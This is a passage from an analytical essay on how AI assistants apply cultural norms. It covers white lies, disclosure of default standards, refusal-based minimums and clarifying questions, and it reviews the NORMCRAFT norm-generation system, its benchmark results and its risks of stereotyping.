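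Strict rules against white lies fit some cultures better than others. Many Chinese adults approved of denying one's own good deed, and Iranians exchange offers and refusals that neither side takes literally. An assistant that never says anything untrue can write such phrases for a user but can't fully take part in the ritual. Anthropic and OpenAI may still be right to accept this limitation. People need to be able to trust what an assistant tells them, and someone unfamiliar with the ritual could mistake a polite untruth for a fact.

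Anthropic asks Claude to act, where feasible, in ways that people with very different worldviews could reasonably accept, and to be wary of making the world more uniform. It also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. These two aims conflict when the woman makes a decision that her in-laws do not accept. Claude then has to judge whether the in-laws are being reasonable, and that judgment may itself reflect one culture's norms.

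### Building the answers into an assistant

Developers can write a single standard into the rules and example answers they use for training. This gives consistent results, but users may not notice that the assistant is applying a standard. The assistant could tell them whose norm it is using, for example, "I have written this the way American career guides recommend." Users could then ask for something else. The assistant could also say when people chose a rule by a public procedure, so that users know where the default came from.

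Such statements may be inaccurate. In the tests of everyday norms, models' defaults were closer to the models' own estimates of American norms than to what Americans said, so labeling them "American" could mislead users. Users may also stop reading a notice that appears on every draft. The notice also goes to the user, so it doesn't help the buyer who receives the bluff.

To apply a common minimum, developers train an assistant to refuse certain requests and help with the rest. One problem with this design is rewards that outweigh penalties. Another is that it doesn't specify how the assistant should answer the many requests it allows. If the employee just asks for a self-appraisal, the assistant still has to choose between "I led" and "we completed", and will probably use its default.

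An assistant trying to follow a user's norms can ask her questions. "Does your manager already know that you led the project?" could settle the employee's case in one exchange. But people who ask for a quick draft may not want to answer questions, and newcomers to a country often don't know its norms. The wording of a question can also steer the user toward one answer, as in "Do you want to sound confident or self-deprecating?" In the seller's case, the assistant would be asking the only person who gains from the bluff.

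An assistant needs to know the norms of the people affected in order to follow them. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this job between two models. The first reads the request and writes down the local norms that seem to apply, and the second uses them to write the answer. If a user asks about sunscreen for a trip, for instance, the first model may list local expectations about clothing, and the second then also mentions suitable clothes. Because the norms are written as text, a developer or user could inspect them before the assistant relies on them.

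The researchers trained the first model on 1,290 examples based on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. Each norm appeared in one or more kinds of scene, in which someone had not yet acted, had followed the norm, or had broken it. This teaches the model to distinguish what a person did from what people expected. The researchers then tested the system on 483 questions with known local norms, using a small model to write the answers. The table shows how often an answer included at least one expected norm, and what share of the norms in an answer were expected ones.

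| Method | Answers with at least one expected norm | Share of stated norms that matched |
|---|---|---|
| The small model alone | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| With norms from a larger, untrained model | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| With norms from the same larger model after training | 76.8% | 53.2% |

Most of the improvement in the first measure came simply from having a larger model write out the norms. The special training mainly made the answers more precise. When two people checked answers to 50 of the questions, the trained model did no better than an untrained one that had seen three examples. The trained model improved the answers of all 14 models the researchers tried, but larger models generally gained less, so the leading assistants might benefit little.

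These tests measure whether an answer contains the expected norm, not whether it helps the user, which is a serious limitation for the woman with the evening classes. The researchers took their norms from the PACT statements that followed the culture and left out the conflicting personal preferences. Their model could therefore answer her request by saying that daughters-in-law should obey, and the second model might then soften her refusal or advise against it. That could count as an improvement by the measures in the table.

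Relying on country labels can also lead to stereotyping. The training set contains about five norms per country or region, far too few to represent the differences between families, generations and cities. Cheng and colleagues also use countries as a practical substitute for culture, but note that the relevant group could be larger or much smaller. They found that the three models they tested violated norms less often for countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China and South Korea. An assistant that tried to apply local norms everywhere could therefore serve Western users better even if its developer treated every country alike.

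Zhang, Li and colleagues recognize many of these dangers, warning that their system could turn a common practice into an obligation or help perpetuate discrimination. The system also has no measure of confidence in a norm and no way to choose between conflicting norms. A wrong norm can carry over into the final answer, just as false statements about local customs misled the models that Arif and colleagues tested.

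The researchers therefore recommend presenting each norm as a limited expectation and letting users explain their circumstances, dispute the norm or reject the advice. The woman could then tell the assistant that she knows what her in-laws expect and wants to refuse anyway. The recommendation would not help a car buyer, who never sees the norm that the seller's assistant applied.
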